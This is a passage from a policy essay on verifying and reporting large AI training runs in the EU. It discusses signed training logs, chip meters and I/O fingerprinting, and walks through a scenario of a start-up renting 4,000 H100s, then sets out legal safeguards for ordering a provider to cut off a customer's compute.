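Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of up to about 2 billion parameters, and it slowed training by up to 19 per cent. The same slowdown could add $9.5 million to the cost of a $50 million run, though the figure might be quite different at that scale. The system also works only if the developer cannot forge or alter the hidden software that signs the log. The person checking the log needs the model's full starting state, so the system reveals more than the size of the run.

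Even a perfect log would cover only the run it records. Showing that a developer hadn't secretly trained a second model would require accounting for all of the developer's chips. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Ansari warns that they were designed to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

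*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data centre to compute a fingerprint of all the data passing through. An auditor could later demand some of the original data, check it against the fingerprints and examine it in a facility designed to protect its confidentiality. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

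Fingerprinting traffic might be acceptable in a data centre with one developer, but in a shared cloud it would process every customer's traffic, as Scarlet's music filter would have done. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing by itself, but a court might still call the system general monitoring because its purpose is to let someone check the traffic later.

Mandatory proofs would also restrict developers' freedom to conduct a business, and lawmakers would find it hard to justify requiring technology that doesn't work at the necessary scale. If the technology did work, they would find inspection harder to defend, because a less intrusive alternative would exist.

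### Four thousand chips for three months

Suppose the EU has adopted a regulation requiring providers to report any customer whose billed chip-hours could have produced 10^25 FLOP. A start-up in Lyon rents 4,000 H100s from a provider in Frankfurt for 90 days. At a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips could perform at most about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

| Day | What happens | Who learns what |
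|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The start-up supplies its registration papers and owners' details, and the provider explains the reporting rule | The provider learns who its customer is |
| From day 1 | The billing system counts 96,000 chip-hours a day | The provider and the start-up see the total, as they would anyway |
| 15 | The ceiling passes half the threshold, and the provider sends a warning | The start-up learns that a report is likely |
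| 29 | The ceiling passes 10^25, and the provider files a report | The Commission learns the start-up's identity and chip-hours, and the start-up gets a copy |
| 32 | The Commission finds no notification from the start-up and asks for an explanation | The start-up learns why the Commission is interested |
| 53 | The deadline for a reply passes | The Commission has an explanation, or knows that it doesn't |
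| 90 | The rental ends, and the provider reports the final total | The Commission learns that the start-up used 8.64 million chip-hours |

If the start-up is training one model and its chips average 40 per cent of top speed, it will cross the threshold on day 73. But it knew its plans before it began, so it should have notified the Commission well before the provider's report on day 29. The Commission would then match the report to the notification and have no reason to contact anyone.

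The start-up could also have an innocent reason for not notifying. It might be running a chatbot or training several smaller models, or its chips might average less than 32 per cent of top speed and so never reach 10^25. A short explanation with some supporting records should normally be enough. The regulation would need to create a separate power to request that explanation, because Article 91 may not cover a company that isn't developing a general-purpose model.

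Suppose the start-up doesn't reply, and a former employee tells the Commission that it is training a large model for sale in Europe. The Commission could ask a judge to order two weeks of power measurements on those 4,000 chips. If the measurements suggested training, the Commission could open proceedings against the start-up and eventually fine it. The provider still wouldn't have opened any of the start-up's files or shut off the chips.

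### When the provider could switch off the chips

A customer's failure to notify the Commission shouldn't be enough to justify cutting it off, since a fine can punish that breach without stopping its work. A cut-off is easier to justify with evidence of an imminent and serious danger, for instance that the customer's model is helping someone attack hospitals.

Even then, the Commission should normally act against the developer first. Under its July 2026 rules, it can order urgent interim measures, including measures to keep a model off the market, when there is an apparent breach of the AI Act and a risk of serious damage. An order to the compute provider makes sense if the developer ignores the Commission or if a delay of a few hours could be disastrous.

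The order should come from a judge, or from an authority whose decision a judge reviews within about two days. It should name the account, give reasons and expire after a week unless the judge renews it. The customer should receive it at the same time as the provider, unless knowing in advance would increase the danger. The provider should save a copy of the customer's work before stopping the chips, so that a mistake doesn't destroy weeks of training. The provider also needs protection from lawsuits for obeying the order.

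A quick appeal matters because idle chips are expensive. Under the Commission's rules, a developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before it can be fined. That is reasonable for a fine, but leaving this start-up's 4,000 chips idle for 21 days would cost it about $4 million at $2 an hour per chip.

The start-up needs access to the evidence to appeal properly. The Commission's rules are a workable model: they let a company's outside lawyers and technical experts examine confidential documents without showing them to its staff. The start-up could then challenge the interpretation of a power reading, for example, without learning the provider's business secrets.

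Those rules don't set a date for deleting evidence, so a compute law would need one. If a report matches a notification or the customer explains it satisfactorily, the Commission could delete the report after six months. It would have to keep disputed reports longer, because it has five years to impose a fine.

The law should also prohibit the Commission from passing the reports to tax or immigration authorities, and prohibit the provider from giving them to its sales staff or AI researchers. The Commission's current rules limit how a company and its advisers may use documents from the Commission's file, but a compute law would need to impose similar limits on the Commission itself.
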